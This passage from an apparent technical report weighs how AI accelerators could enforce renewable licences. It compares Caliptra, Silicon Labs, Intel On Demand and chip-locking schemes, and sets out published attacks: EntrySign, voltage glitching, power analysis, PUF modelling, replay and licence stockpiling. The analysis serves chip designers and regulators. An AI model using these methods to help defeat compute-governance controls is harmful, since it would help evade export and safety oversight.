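5. If the hashes match, the chip uses those public keys to check the signatures. If the signatures are valid too, it switches on a signal for the level it has granted.

The token has these fields:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Length | 4 |
| Device identifier | 32 |
| Access level, with padding | 4 |
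| Nonce | 48 |
| ECDSA public key (P-384 curve) | 96 |
| ML-DSA-87 public key | 2,592 |
| ECDSA signature | 96 |
| ML-DSA-87 signature, with padding | 4,628 |
| Total | 7,500 |

ML-DSA is a newer signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers, and it takes up 96% of the token. Using it alongside ECDSA protects the chip if a quantum computer breaks the older scheme or if someone finds a flaw in the newer one. The size hardly matters for a single exchange, but it would in Petrie's embedded design, where he suggests that some blocks use quantum-resistant signatures. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip needed their own ML-DSA-87 signature, one renewal would take about 46 megabytes.

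The size of the keys also explains why the chip stores only hashes. Eight pairs of public keys would fill 21,504 bytes of fuses, while eight hashes fill 384. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the maker writes the hashes during manufacturing and then locks those fuses. Because each level has a different pair of keys, the maker can let a repair contractor open level 2 and keep level 7 to itself. The contractor could not open level 7 by changing the 2 in the token to a 7, because the chip would look up the level-7 hash and the contractor's keys would not match it.

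Caliptra has a simpler lock for use inside the factory. The engineer supplies a secret token, which the chip hashes and compares with a value in its fuses. CHIPS Alliance accepts this weaker method because the chip is still in an authorised facility. It would be a poor way to unlock a chip remotely, since anyone who intercepted the token could send it to the same chip again.

It is less clear which AI accelerators include the production exchange. All four founding companies design such chips, but the specification is a blueprint for makers and does not describe a particular product. Version 2.1 was finalised only in October 2025. A maker's announcement that a chip "has Caliptra" would not settle the matter, because the chip might use Caliptra's older passive mode, in which Caliptra measures firmware while the rest of the chip manages its own startup. The specification is therefore better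 evidence that large chip firms have worked out how to do a remote unlock than that any accelerator in a data centre today can perform this one.

### Why debugging is an easier case than licensing

Caliptra's exchange has nearly everything an AI licence needs: a fresh nonce, a device identifier, signatures that a chip can check without holding a signing key, and several levels of permission. It lacks a field for the allowance, which a maker could easily add.

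The difference in use is larger. Suppose one accelerator in a thousand needs debugging each year. A site with 100,000 chips would then perform 100 debug unlocks a year, but about 1.2 million renewals on thirty-day licences. A debug unlock also adds privileges to a chip that already works, so if the exchange fails, an engineer can try again later without affecting customers. If a licence renewal fails for long enough, the chip stops and interrupts any training run that is using it.

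Two of Caliptra's precautions would also interfere with licence renewal. The exchange can run in firmware after the chip has started, but only if the engineer set the debug pin before the chip came out of reset. An accelerator that reused the mechanism unchanged would have to restart to renew its licence, and would erase the secret it needs to attest. A maker could drop both precautions, since they exist to keep a debugger away from the chip's secrets, but it would then have to test a new design.

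After a successful check, Caliptra sends the granted level to the rest of the chip, which makes the final decision about what to open. This division makes sense because many companies will build Caliptra into different processors. If it were used to enforce a licence, however, the accelerator maker would design the gate and the wire leading to it, and public scrutiny of Caliptra would not show whether they were sound.

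### Delegated access on Silicon Labs chips

Silicon Labs makes microcontrollers, small processors for products such as smart locks and sensors. Its *Debug Unlock* describes a scheme that lets one company pass to another the power to unlock a chip.

For example, a firm that builds radio modules might sell them to a company that makes door locks. The module firm holds a private "command key" and writes the public half permanently into every chip. The lock company creates a separate key pair for each device and sends the public half to the module firm, which signs an access certificate. The certificate contains that public key, the chip's serial number and a list of the debugging functions its holder may unlock. The lock company can then answer the chip's challenges without contacting the module firm again.

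When a lock fails, the company reads out the chip's 16-byte random challenge, signs it with the private key for that device, and gives a contractor the lock and the resulting token. The chip uses the command key to check the certificate, compares the serial number with its own, and uses the key in the certificate to check the signature on the challenge. It opens a function only if the certificate allows it and the token requests it.

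An issuer of AI licences could borrow this arrangement. It might sign one certificate per chip that lets a regional office grant up to 24 hours at a time, and leave the daily renewals to that office. The issuer's main key would come out of its HSM much less often, an advantage Silicon Labs claims for delegation. A thief who stole the key for one device could unlock only that device.

But the certificate has no expiry date, so the lock company can keep making tokens indefinitely. That is reasonable between business partners. An AI issuer would probably want to withdraw its permission if a hostile government took control of the regional office. To do that, it would need either certificates that expire or a way to tell the chip to reject a certificate.

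The challenge also differs from Caliptra's in that it stays the same until someone "rolls" it, or replaces it with a new random value. The debugging port closes whenever the chip resets, but the contractor can reopen it with the same token as often as necessary. This is deliberate, because someone hunting for a fault may restart a device dozens of times in an afternoon. To end the contractor's access, the lock company gets the device back and rolls the challenge.

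The token keeps working until the contractor returns the device, even if that never happens. In a licence-gated accelerator, the same rule would let a user replay a token indefinitely. A maker that adapted a debugging block for licensing would therefore have to change the rule for when the challenge expires, even though every signature in the original scheme is sound.

Silicon Labs also warns that if a customer mistakenly turns on the secure lock before writing a command key into the chip, nobody can ever debug or reprogram that chip. The microcontroller costs only a few dollars, but a production line that made the same mistake with a batch of accelerators could lose millions.

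### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

Intel On Demand is the closest commercial precedent, because it used signed permissions to withhold features from the chip's owner. Intel built extra circuits into some Xeon server processors and switched them on for customers who paid. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* lists circuits for protected memory, data movement, load balancing and analytics, among others. Intel sold them through one-time activation or pay-per-use, with partners such as HPE and Lenovo.

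The programme was originally called Software Defined Silicon. Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, proposed its Linux driver and described how a feature is unlocked. The server first writes a key certificate into permanent memory on the processor. It then writes a "capability activation payload", in effect the licence, which the processor authenticates using the certificate. The feature becomes available only after the owner turns the machine fully off and on again.

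The processor issues no challenge. The licence format documented by Intel (2022) contains a licence number, the processor's own inventory number and a list of features, but no nonce or expiry date. A permanent activation needs neither, because loading the licence a second time only switches on features that are already on, and the inventory number should stop the owner from using the licence on another processor. Petrie's firmware licence needs a record of used licences only because each licence adds to an allowance.

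The pay-per-use version was closer to an AI licence. The processor kept a count for each paid feature, by default in units of one second, and a total of its powered-on time. It could report these counts to a remote party, which could verify them through attestation. However, the counts went up for billing, and the licence format includes no limit at which a feature would stop, whereas an AI allowance has to count down and then halt the chip.

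Intel also designed the hardware for occasional purchases. The processor allowed only a few licence operations between power cycles, and a three-bit field holds the maximum, so it could not exceed seven. If an accelerator had the same limit and needed a new licence every day, its owner would have to power it down at least once a week. Intel's registers give warnings when the licence memory has used 50%, 75% and 90% of the updates it can tolerate. A customer who buys two features will probably never see a warning, but daily licences would require more than 1,800 writes over five years, so a maker would have to choose memory that could withstand them.

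Intel appears to have abandoned On Demand. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* draws the same conclusion from the archived code and the removal of most On Demand documents from Intel's website, but quotes no announcement. It is unclear whether owners of the older processors can still buy activations.

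The complaint that Tom's Hardware describes was commercial. Customers felt that Intel was charging them twice for circuits already in their servers. This is weak evidence against mandatory licensing, because buyers who disliked On Demand could choose another processor, and a rule covering every maker would remove that choice. The complaint does suggest that voluntary adoption would be slow.

On Demand provides some evidence that licensing would work. Intel put a lock that accepts signed, chip-specific permissions into ordinary server processors and sold it through ordinary suppliers. But a Xeon without a licence still worked as a processor and lacked only some extra features. Few owners would spend much to break such a lock, so its record is little guide to how well a licence gate would hold up if breaking it unlocked the whole accelerator.

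### A chip that accepts any answer

All of these protocols end with a yes-or-no check inside the chip. Even a correct protocol gives no protection if the chip computes the result incorrectly or doesn't act on it.

The plainest example of a failed check comes from Microchip, another maker of microcontrollers. In its standard protocol, an outside computer sends a command and the chip replies with a 128-bit challenge. The computer must answer with a 256-bit HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. Microchip's *Challenge-Response* warns that chips in the PIC32CM PL10 family send a challenge but accept any answer without checking it, then report that the command was valid.

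The warning covers the whole chip family and gives no cause or fix. A customer can still set a command to "locked", which makes the chip reject it outright, but then the customer's own engineers cannot use it either.

Such a fault is easy to overlook because the exchange looks normal in legitimate use. The chip sends a challenge, an engineer computes the right response, and the command succeeds. The fault is discovered only when someone sends a wrong response and the chip accepts it. Anyone testing a licence gate should therefore spend much of the time on licences that ought to fail, such as last month's, another chip's, or a genuine one with one digit of the allowance changed. A regulator could buy accelerators at random and try all of these without knowing any design secrets.

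The issuer would probably not notice the fault from its own records, because honest customers would keep forwarding challenges and receiving licences, and their chips would behave as expected.

### EntrySign and the wrong kind of fingerprint

AMD's processors checked signatures on their microcode, the lowest layer of instructions inside a processor, but an error in one step of the check let outsiders forge patches that the processors accepted. Security researchers at Google published the details in March 2025 and named the flaw EntrySign.

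The processor stores a short fingerprint of AMD's public key, and each microcode patch includes the full key, much as a Caliptra token does. If the full key's fingerprint matches the stored one, the processor uses that key to check the patch's signature. This is safe only if nobody can make another key with the same fingerprint.

AMD had computed the fingerprint with a message authentication code, but it needed a hash function designed to prevent such matches. A message authentication code gives that protection only while its key is secret. AMD had used the same key in many processors, and the researchers found that it was an example key printed in an American government standard. They could therefore create a key pair whose public key matched AMD's fingerprint, and the processor accepted patches they signed with the private key.

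EntrySign defeated the assumption that the party checking a signature has the right public key, without breaking the signature algorithm or stealing AMD's private key. The definition by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on that assumption when it specifies how hard it should be to forge a signature under a given public key.

As a demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. If a licence-gated chip took its nonces from that instruction, the same change would make every challenge identical, and one genuine licence would unlock the chip permanently.

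The flaw affected AMD's first four generations of Zen processors, which went on sale from 2017, and AMD later added the fifth to the list. An attacker needed administrator control of the machine, and the altered microcode disappeared when the machine restarted. These conditions give a cloud company some protection from its tenants, but they do much less to stop a chip's owner, who already has administrator control and can reload the altered microcode after each restart.

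AMD replaced the fingerprint function with a stronger one and updated a separate security processor so that the new check would be in place before anyone could load a forged patch. Caliptra should not have the same flaw, because it makes its fingerprints with SHA2-384, a standard hash function, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second key with the same SHA2-384 fingerprint. EntrySign is still a warning for licensing, because checking a key against a stored hash is a common way to save space, and the mistake stayed in AMD's products for years.

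### A voltage glitch and a heated seat

Fault injection is a physical attack on a chip while it runs a correct check. The attacker disturbs the power supply, or uses a laser or magnetic pulse, to make the chip err as it decides whether to accept an input.

In August 2023 Christian Werling and colleagues, most of them from the Technical University of Berlin, described at the Black Hat security conference how they had turned on a Tesla's heated rear seats without paying. Tesla had installed the seats in some cars and charged owners to switch them on through software. The researchers used cheap, widely available equipment to disturb the voltage of the AMD processor in the car's entertainment computer while it was starting up. The processor's security block then accepted code that it should have rejected, which gave the researchers full control of the computer's operating system and let them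 turn on the seats. They also extracted a secret key that identified the car to Tesla's service network.

The glitch defeated secure boot rather than the check on the seats itself. This gave the researchers control of the software that determined which features the owner had bought. Petrie's firmware licence depends on secure boot in the same way.

No software update could correct the underlying fault, because the code the researchers attacked is permanently built into the processor, but Tesla did limit the consequences. Werling later said Tesla had told his team that the demonstration relied on older firmware. In newer versions, a separate computer in the car requires Tesla's signature before accepting a change to a paid feature, so an attacker would also have to find a flaw in that computer.

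Petrie defends firmware licensing on the grounds that such attacks may be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The Tesla case does not refute this, since someone had to take apart a car's computer and attach wires to it. But a smuggler would gain much more from unlocking accelerators than a Tesla owner gains from unlocking a heated seat. If one technician needed a full working day per accelerator, 10,000 accelerators would take about 40 years of labour, which a team of 50 could finish in ten months. The labour cost would be modest for chips that each sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The argument for firmware then depends on how often an attempt fails or ruins the chip, which nobody can measure on a licensed accelerator until one exists.

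### Repairing a check that the owner wants broken

EntrySign was fairly easy to repair because AMD and most of its customers wanted it fixed. Hospitals and banks install security updates to keep intruders out. But an owner who discovers that an accelerator accepts forged licences has a strong reason not to install the update that would stop it.

The issuer can refuse to renew a licence until the chip attests that it is running the corrected firmware. With thirty-day licences, most honest data centres would then have to update within a month. But an owner who has already bypassed a chip's licence check needs no further licences for it and could keep it on the old firmware.

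Redundant gates would not help against faults like Microchip's or AMD's, because every copy would contain the same mistake. Petrie's mixture of block types would help only if different teams designed the types and did not share a mistaken assumption.

The issuer might look for chips that have stopped requesting licences. Most of those will be broken or retired, so someone would have to visit to find out which were still running. A monitoring tool such as Fleet Intelligence could narrow the search if the owner left it installed. A careful owner would avoid this check by continuing to request licences for chips that no longer needed them.

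## Designs in which the chip holds a secret

Some of the block types in Petrie's design share a secret with the issuer, as a backup in case someone breaks the signature scheme. Unlike a public key, that secret is worth extracting. Most older unlock exchanges also depend on a shared secret, and researchers have broken two exchanges that millions of people used.

### A shared key for each chip

Suppose the maker writes a random 256-bit key K into each chip before selling it and gives the issuer a copy. When the chip sends out its identity ID and a nonce N, the issuer looks up K, chooses an allowance a and computes a message authentication code:

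t = MAC(K, (ID, N, a))

The issuer sends back a and t. The chip recomputes the tag with its own copy of K and adds the allowance if the two tags match. Petrie's variant uses AES-256, a standard cipher, and stores the key in antifuses, which start out as gaps in the circuit and conduct permanently once the maker programs them.

A shared key also stops relay attacks. The issuer computes the tag with the key of the chip named in the request, so a smuggled chip will reject a licence obtained in an approved chip's name.

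A tag takes only 16 bytes, so renewing a chip with 10,000 blocks would need about 160 kilobytes of tags, compared with 46 megabytes of quantum-resistant signatures like Caliptra's. A quantum computer would not help the owner much, because the best known quantum attack on a good 256-bit cipher is a faster key search, which would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Petrie's estimate of the circuit's size is almost certainly too low, although his conclusion still holds. He gives 20 square micrometres for an AES circuit protected against leaks, on a manufacturing process where a single logic gate takes up a little under one square micrometre. Fewer than thirty gates would fit in that area, and even the smallest AES circuits need about 2,000. If a protected circuit needs 6,000 gates, 10,000 such circuits would use about 0.3% of the transistors on an H100, which is still less than the signature checkers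 would use.

The main drawback is that the secret exists in several places. The factory handles it, the chip holds it, and the issuer needs a database of every key it has assigned. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the database would be about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. A thief who copied it could write licences for every chip listed, whereas an owner who extracted the keys from one chip could write licences only for that chip.

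### A car key with 40 secret bits

The Digital Signature Transponder (DST) is a small radio chip that Texas Instruments made for car keys and for Speedpass, a keyring tag used to pay for petrol at ExxonMobil stations. Despite its name, it does not make digital signatures. When a driver turns the key, the car sends a 40-bit challenge. The transponder encrypts the challenge with a 40-bit secret key and returns 24 bits of the result. The car repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and lets fuel reach the engine only if the answers match. The car corresponds to a licence-gated accelerator and the transponder to the issuer.

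Bono, Green and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, recovered a transponder's secret key from two recorded exchanges. They first had to reconstruct the cipher, because Texas Instruments had not published its details. They started from a rough, partly incorrect diagram in a conference presentation and worked out the rest by giving an ordinary transponder keys and challenges they had chosen and studying its responses.

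They then tried every key. There are 2⁴⁰ keys, or about 1.1 trillion, but only 2²⁴ possible answers, so about 65,000 keys fit any single exchange. A second exchange nearly always leaves one. A fast PC of the time could test fewer than 200,000 keys a second. The team programmed a circuit board costing less than $200 to test 16 million a second, and connected sixteen of them for less than $3,500. When Texas Instruments supplied five test transponders, the boards found all five keys in under two hours. The researchers also bought petrol several times in one day with a simulated tag, and started their own 2005 Ford with a copy of its ignition key that contained no transponder.

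The attack worked because the key was short. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so the same sixteen boards would need about 4 × 10²² years to search for a 128-bit key. Bono and colleagues recommended a public, well-studied algorithm with a key of at least 128 bits. Petrie's AES blocks would follow that advice, so an owner could record every licence for years without learning anything useful about K.

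If the key is short, an attacker who can choose the challenge can find it even faster. Bono and colleagues estimated that about 10 gigabytes of tables, precomputed for a chosen challenge, would let a PC find a key in under a minute. The owner of an accelerator could try the same attack by sending the issuer a nonce it had chosen, but nobody could compute such tables for a 128-bit key.

ExxonMobil had a second protection, because its network looked for suspicious purchases and could disable a copied tag. A car checks its key offline, so it lacks this protection, as would an accelerator that accepts licences its owner has written.

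### Measuring the power supply

A long key does not protect a chip if an attacker can measure the chip while it uses the key. A circuit draws slightly different amounts of current depending on the bits it handles. In differential power analysis, the attacker records the current during many encryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and calculates how the current should have varied if the guess were right. The calculation from the correct guess matches the recordings best. An attacker who can work through a 256-bit key eight bits at a time has to test at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, instead of 2²⁵⁶.

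KeeLoq is a system for garage doors and car remotes. *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues, 2008) reported the first successful differential power analysis of commercial KeeLoq products. The analysis recovered both the secret key of a remote control and the manufacturer key stored in a receiver.

The manufacturer key mattered more because a maker could use it to calculate each remote's own key from the remote's serial number. Receivers held the manufacturer key so that they could calculate the key of any new remote a customer paired with them. An attacker who extracted it from one receiver could calculate the keys of other remotes of that make.

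An AI issuer might like this shortcut because one master key and a list of serial numbers could replace the 320-gigabyte database. It would be much safer than KeeLoq if the master key never left the issuer and the factory. Each accelerator only has to check its own licences, so the maker can store the key derived for that chip on it, without the master key.

The owner could still attack the individual keys, and is well placed to do so because they supply the power. Petrie defends against this by using circuits that even out their power consumption and by giving each block a different key. If an automated test bench needed one minute per block, extracting 10,000 keys from one chip would take about a week, and extracting them from 10,000 chips would take a single bench 190 years. The neighbouring blocks would also add noise to each measurement. But if a maker saved money by giving all the blocks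 on a chip the same key, the bench could finish a chip every minute.

### Circuits that answer from their own imperfections

Chips made from the same design differ slightly. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that uses those differences to produce responses to challenges, so the maker does not have to write a key into the chip. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes weak PUFs, which may have only one challenge, from strong PUFs, which have too many to record them all.

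A weak PUF is mostly a way to store a key. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) gives the example of static memory (SRAM), whose cells settle at 0 or 1 in roughly the same pattern each time the power comes on. A chip could turn that pattern into the shared key K, so an attacker who opened the chip with the power off would find no stored key to read. However, the chip has to correct the cells that settle differently from last time. Rührmair and colleagues warn that an attacker who probes the cells' output can still learn the key.

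A strong PUF could replace the cipher. In the most common type, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through 64 stages. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals cross over or go straight at one stage. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs one bit that indicates which signal arrived first.

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, write the response as

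r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

where wᵢ is the difference in delay between the two paths at stage i. The value of xᵢ is +1 if the signals cross an even number of times from stage i onwards, and −1 if they cross an odd number of times. Take a circuit with only three stages and differences of 5, −3 and 4 picoseconds. With no crossings the total is 6, so the response is +1. A crossing at the second stage alone gives −5 + 3 + 4 = 2, and the response is still +1. A crossing at the third stage alone reverses all three signs and changes the response to −1.

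Anyone who knows the delays can use the formula to predict responses. Each recorded challenge and response shows whether one weighted sum is positive or negative. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adjusts the weights until they reproduce the recorded responses, and can then predict responses to new challenges.

Designers responded by running several arbiters on the same challenge and combining their outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of the outputs are 1. Rührmair and colleagues attacked both versions. To apply their results to licensing, suppose a licence must contain the responses to 128 challenges, which the chip and the issuer both derive from the nonce. An owner who reads one licence a day collects 128 challenge-response pairs a day.

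| 64-stage PUF | Pairs | Correct predictions | Training time | Days of licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds | 5 |
| One arbiter | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds | 20 |
| One arbiter | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds | 141 |
| Four arbiters, XOR | 12,000 | 99% | 4 minutes | 94 |
| Five arbiters, XOR | 80,000 | 99% | 2 hours | 625 |
| Six arbiters, XOR | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours | 1,563 |

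These pairs came from simulated circuits, but later tests on real silicon gave very similar results. Even 95% accuracy would probably be enough to forge a licence. A real arbiter PUF gives a different answer about 5% of the time after a temperature change of 45°C, so the chip has to tolerate some errors. If it required at least 115 correct responses out of 128, the owner's 95% accurate predictor would pass more than 99 times in 100.

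Adding arbiters quickly increases the number of pairs this attack needs. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reports that in one set of tests, logistic regression used 10 million pairs for seven arbiters and 40 million for eight, and failed on nine with 100 million. Collecting 40 million pairs from daily licences would take more than 800 years. But adding arbiters also makes the circuit err more often, because one wrong arbiter is enough to change the XOR's output.

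Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues found a way to model the arbiters one at a time (*Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack*, 2023). They chose a random challenge and sixteen close variants of it, each with the sign of one x reversed. If many variants change the response, at least one arbiter's race must have been nearly a tie. A search program then looks for a set of delays that explains the near-ties, and usually finds those of one arbiter. Repeated runs find the others.

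In simulations with sixteen arbiters, Sayadi and colleagues modelled individual arbiters with about 94% accuracy from 320,000 data points, or 5.4 million pairs. They call this a practical success, but that seems overstated. If the arbiters' errors are independent, sixteen models with 94% accuracy predict the XOR correctly only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A combined attack on ten arbiters is more convincing, because it predicted the final output with 93% accuracy from 3.4 million pairs.

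An owner could try this on an issuer by submitting chosen nonces, since the issuer would answer with the PUF's responses. The designer can prevent this by hashing the nonce to produce the 128 challenges, so that the owner can't choose close variants and gets only a small number of random challenge-response pairs. PUFs are usually easier to attack because anyone can query the circuit and read its responses millions of times a second. In a licence gate, the responses can stay inside the chip, so the owner sees only those that the issuer sends.

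To license a chip, the issuer must be able to answer any nonce the chip draws, so it needs a model that predicts the PUF's responses. The maker could build this model in the factory by reading each arbiter separately through a dedicated connection, then blow a fuse to disable that connection. The issuer would then have to protect a database of PUF models instead of a database of keys.

The record of new PUF designs is not encouraging. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* reports that researchers who saw the first machine-learning attacks in 2004 supposed that simple additions such as XOR gates would stop them. It adds that hopes of better resistance to power and timing measurements have also sometimes failed. Fei and colleagues point out that a PUF can pass the standard tests for randomness and still be easy to model. They list a 2018 design that researchers broke in 2020 and a 2020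 design that was broken in 2024. A data-centre chip may stay in use for five years, longer than either design lasted. A standard cipher with a stored key seems the better choice, perhaps with a weak PUF to hold the key.

### Remote activation against chip piracy

Engineers have also designed remote locks to stop a factory from making extra chips and selling them secretly. A chip's designer usually pays another company to manufacture it and cannot easily count how many copies that company makes.

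Yousra Alkabani and Farinaz Koushanfar proposed "active metering" in 2007. Their method adds many useless states to the chip's control circuit. Random manufacturing differences determine which state a new chip starts in, and it is almost always a useless one. The factory reads out the state and sends it to the designer. Only the designer has a map of the states, so only the designer can work out the sequence of inputs that takes the chip to its normal starting point.

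EPIC, which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published in 2008, puts extra XOR gates on some of the chip's internal wires. The circuit computes correctly only when those gates receive the common key, a string of bits that is the same for every chip of that design. Each chip generates its own public and private keys when it first powers up. The factory sends the public key to the designer, who encrypts the common key for that chip and signs the result.

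EPIC has one advantage over a yes-or-no check, which an attacker can defeat by glitching a single result. In EPIC, the common key takes part in the chip's computation, so skipping a step would leave the gates with the wrong bits and the chip would produce nonsense.

Neither scheme suits renewable licences without changes. The exchange happens once, and the same answer can unlock the same chip forever, which is what an honest buyer wants from activation. An issuer that wanted a chip to stop working after thirty days would have to make it erase the common key and repeat the exchange.

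The common key is also a bigger weakness when the adversary is the owner of a licensed accelerator, who already has a working chip, than when it is a pirate, who has to obtain one. In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed how to recover such a key for most of the locked circuits they tested, using the circuit's layout and one working chip. Their program finds an input on which the remaining candidate keys disagree, tries it on the working chip and discards the keys that gave the wrong output. An accelerator is far larger than their test circuits, and designers have since added gates meant to slow such programs down. An owner who recovered the key would still need to force it onto the wires of each smuggled chip.

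### Petrie's hidden bits

Petrie's simplest variant uses no cryptography. Each block holds 10,000 random bits in antifuses, and the issuer keeps a copy. The nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the bits at those positions. No mathematical discovery can break this scheme, but every licence reveals up to 50 more bits of the secret. Using it for all 10,000 blocks on a chip would also require 100 million antifuses, so a maker would probably use it for only some of them.

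Petrie assumes monthly licences and allows for occasional restarts, for a total of about 100 licences over five years. At worst, these reveal 5,000 bits, half of the secret. A new challenge then requires about 25 bits that the owner knows and 25 that the owner has to guess. Petrie concludes that a forgery takes about 2²⁵ guesses, or roughly a year if the block accepts one guess per second.

That is too optimistic for the case he describes. The number of unknown bits varies from one challenge to the next, and the easy challenges help the owner much more than the hard ones hurt. Let f be the share of the secret that the owner knows. At each position the owner either knows the bit, with probability f, or guesses it correctly half the time. If every guess faces a new random challenge, the chance of success is very nearly

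P = (f + (1 − f)/2)⁵⁰ = ((1 + f)/2)⁵⁰

With f = 0.5, this probability is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. At one guess a second, a forgery takes about 20 days on average, not a year. Most successful guesses are on challenges with around 17 unknown bits, and about one challenge in sixty has 17 or fewer.

The assumption that 100 licences reveal 5,000 different bits is too pessimistic, because random challenges often ask for the same bit twice. The expected number of known bits is

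10,000 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) ≈ 3,940

The chance of success falls to about 0.697⁵⁰, and the average time rises to 2.2 years. Petrie's figure of one year lies between the two results because his errors partly cancel out.

A successful guess yields only one licence, so the time needed to guess a licence limits how much the owner can use the block. If a licence allows a month of work and takes 20 days to guess, an owner who keeps the power on could run the block continuously. If guessing takes 2.2 years, the block would work less than 4% of the time.

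Changing the parameters has very uneven effects. The table gives the average time to forge one licence, at one guess per second:

| Secret bits | Bits per licence | Licences seen | If every revealed bit is new | If challenges are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 20 days | 2.2 years |
| 10,000 | 50 | 60 | 72 years | 345 years |
| 10,000 | 50 | 260 | No guessing needed | 25 minutes |
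| 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 2 minutes | 22 years |
| 20,000 | 50 | 100 | 510 years | 1,600 years |

Doubling the size of the secret helps most. Asking for more bits per licence makes each challenge harder to guess but uses up the secret faster. A longer delay between guesses lengthens an attack only in proportion, so waiting ten seconds instead of one turns 20 days into 200.

The number of licences is the hardest factor to control. Petrie's blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off, so a chip that restarts once a week needs about 260 licences over five years. By then, an owner could forge a licence in under half an hour.

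A dishonest owner could falsely claim that the chip had restarted and send the issuer challenges it had chosen itself, instead of random ones from the chip. If each challenge requested 50 bits the owner had not yet seen, 200 requests would reveal the entire secret. The issuer could require the chip to sign its challenges with a device key, but the block would then rely on the cryptography it was meant to do without. A strict limit on requests per chip would be simpler, but would somewhat inconvenience honest owners whose servers crash often.

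The block must also discard its nonce after every wrong answer. In the signature exchange, the chip can safely keep the same nonce until a valid licence arrives, because wrong guesses don't help the owner forge a signature. If a block that relies on hidden bits did the same, the owner could draw new challenges until an unusually easy one appeared, then try every combination of its few unknown bits. If the owner knew half the secret and made one attempt a second, this would take about an hour and a half.

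## How the chip tells a fresh licence from an old one

An owner who cannot forge a licence may still have many genuine ones and could present one a second time, which is called a replay. Each carries the issuer's real signature, so it passes the signature check regardless of its age.

In an example from *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021), Alice and Bob share a secret, and Alice proves she knows it by sending Bob its hash. An eavesdropper records the hash, sends it to Bob the next day and passes as Alice without learning the secret. A stronger hash function would not help, because the attacker does not need to break the hash.

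### Nonce, counter and clock

The exchange described earlier uses a random nonce, which the chip erases after accepting a licence for it. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes of ordinary memory, and the chip needs no record of past licences. To replay a licence, an attacker would have to put the old nonce back in the chip's memory or make the random number generator produce it again.

Petrie's firmware design instead uses licence numbers that only increase, so a chip that has recorded number 40 will accept licence 41 once. The chip must keep this record through a power loss, but it doesn't have to keep the unused part of the current allowance. If a server fails on the third day of licence 41, which runs for thirty days, the owner loses the remaining 27 days of use and has to load licence 42.

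The chip should record the number before it grants the allowance. Writing to antifuses requires a high voltage from outside the security block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable that source. If the chip had already granted the allowance, it would then be running on a licence it had failed to mark as used.

If the chip has a trusted clock, the licence can contain an end date. Loading the same licence twice then gives the owner no extra time, as it would if the licence added 720 hours on each load. But the clock needs a battery to keep running while the server is off, and the owner must not be able to set it back or slow it down. A clock running at half speed would turn thirty days into sixty. An allowance counted in clock cycles is less vulnerable to slowing, since slowing the chip's own clock also slows its work.

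| | Random nonce | Rising counter | Trusted clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory needed | 16 bytes, erased after use | A permanent record of the highest number used | None per licence, but a clock with its own battery |
| After a power loss | The chip draws a new nonce, and a licence in transit is useless | The record survives, and unused licences still work | The licence still works if the clock kept running |
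| What an attacker must restore or alter | The old nonce, or the generator's output | The record of used licences | The time |
| Licences an owner can stockpile | One, for the current nonce | As many as the issuer will sign | As many as the issuer will sign, but each expires on its date |

A chip could also combine a nonce with a clock. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), an attestation framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force, covers devices whose clocks are tamper-proof but not set to the right time. One exchange with a nonce establishes how far off the clock is, and after that, timestamps are enough to show that a message is fresh.

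Each time it powers on, a licensed chip could draw a nonce and start a timer. The issuer would sign the nonce together with the current time T. If the reply arrives w hours after the chip drew the nonce, the true time is between T and T + w, because the issuer cannot have signed the nonce before it existed. The chip should assume the time is T + w, so that an owner who holds back the reply only shortens the licence.

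*Epoch Markers* (Bormann, 2026), a draft standard, describes a way to do without a local clock. A central service called the Epoch Bell sends every device a message at the start of each new period. This works for devices whose owners want the messages to arrive, but the owner of a licensed chip would have a strong reason to drop them. The IETF framework warns that an attacker who drops such messages keeps the device in a past period, and that even a connection able to detect missing messages cannot prevent delays. A chip that received no messages after January would treat January's licence as current forever, unless it stopped working when the messages stopped. It would need some local measure of time to do that.

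### Which licences an owner can hoard

Numbered licences need no challenge, so the issuer could sign a year's supply for a data centre all at once, say licences 41 to 52. If the issuer withdrew its approval a week later, the data centre could keep working for most of the year. Petrie calls this licence stockpiling.

A company can still stockpile some licences even if the issuer refuses to issue them in bulk. Suppose it collects a one-day licence for each chip every day but runs each chip only every other day. After a year it has about 180 unused licences per chip, enough for six months of work that the issuer can no longer stop.

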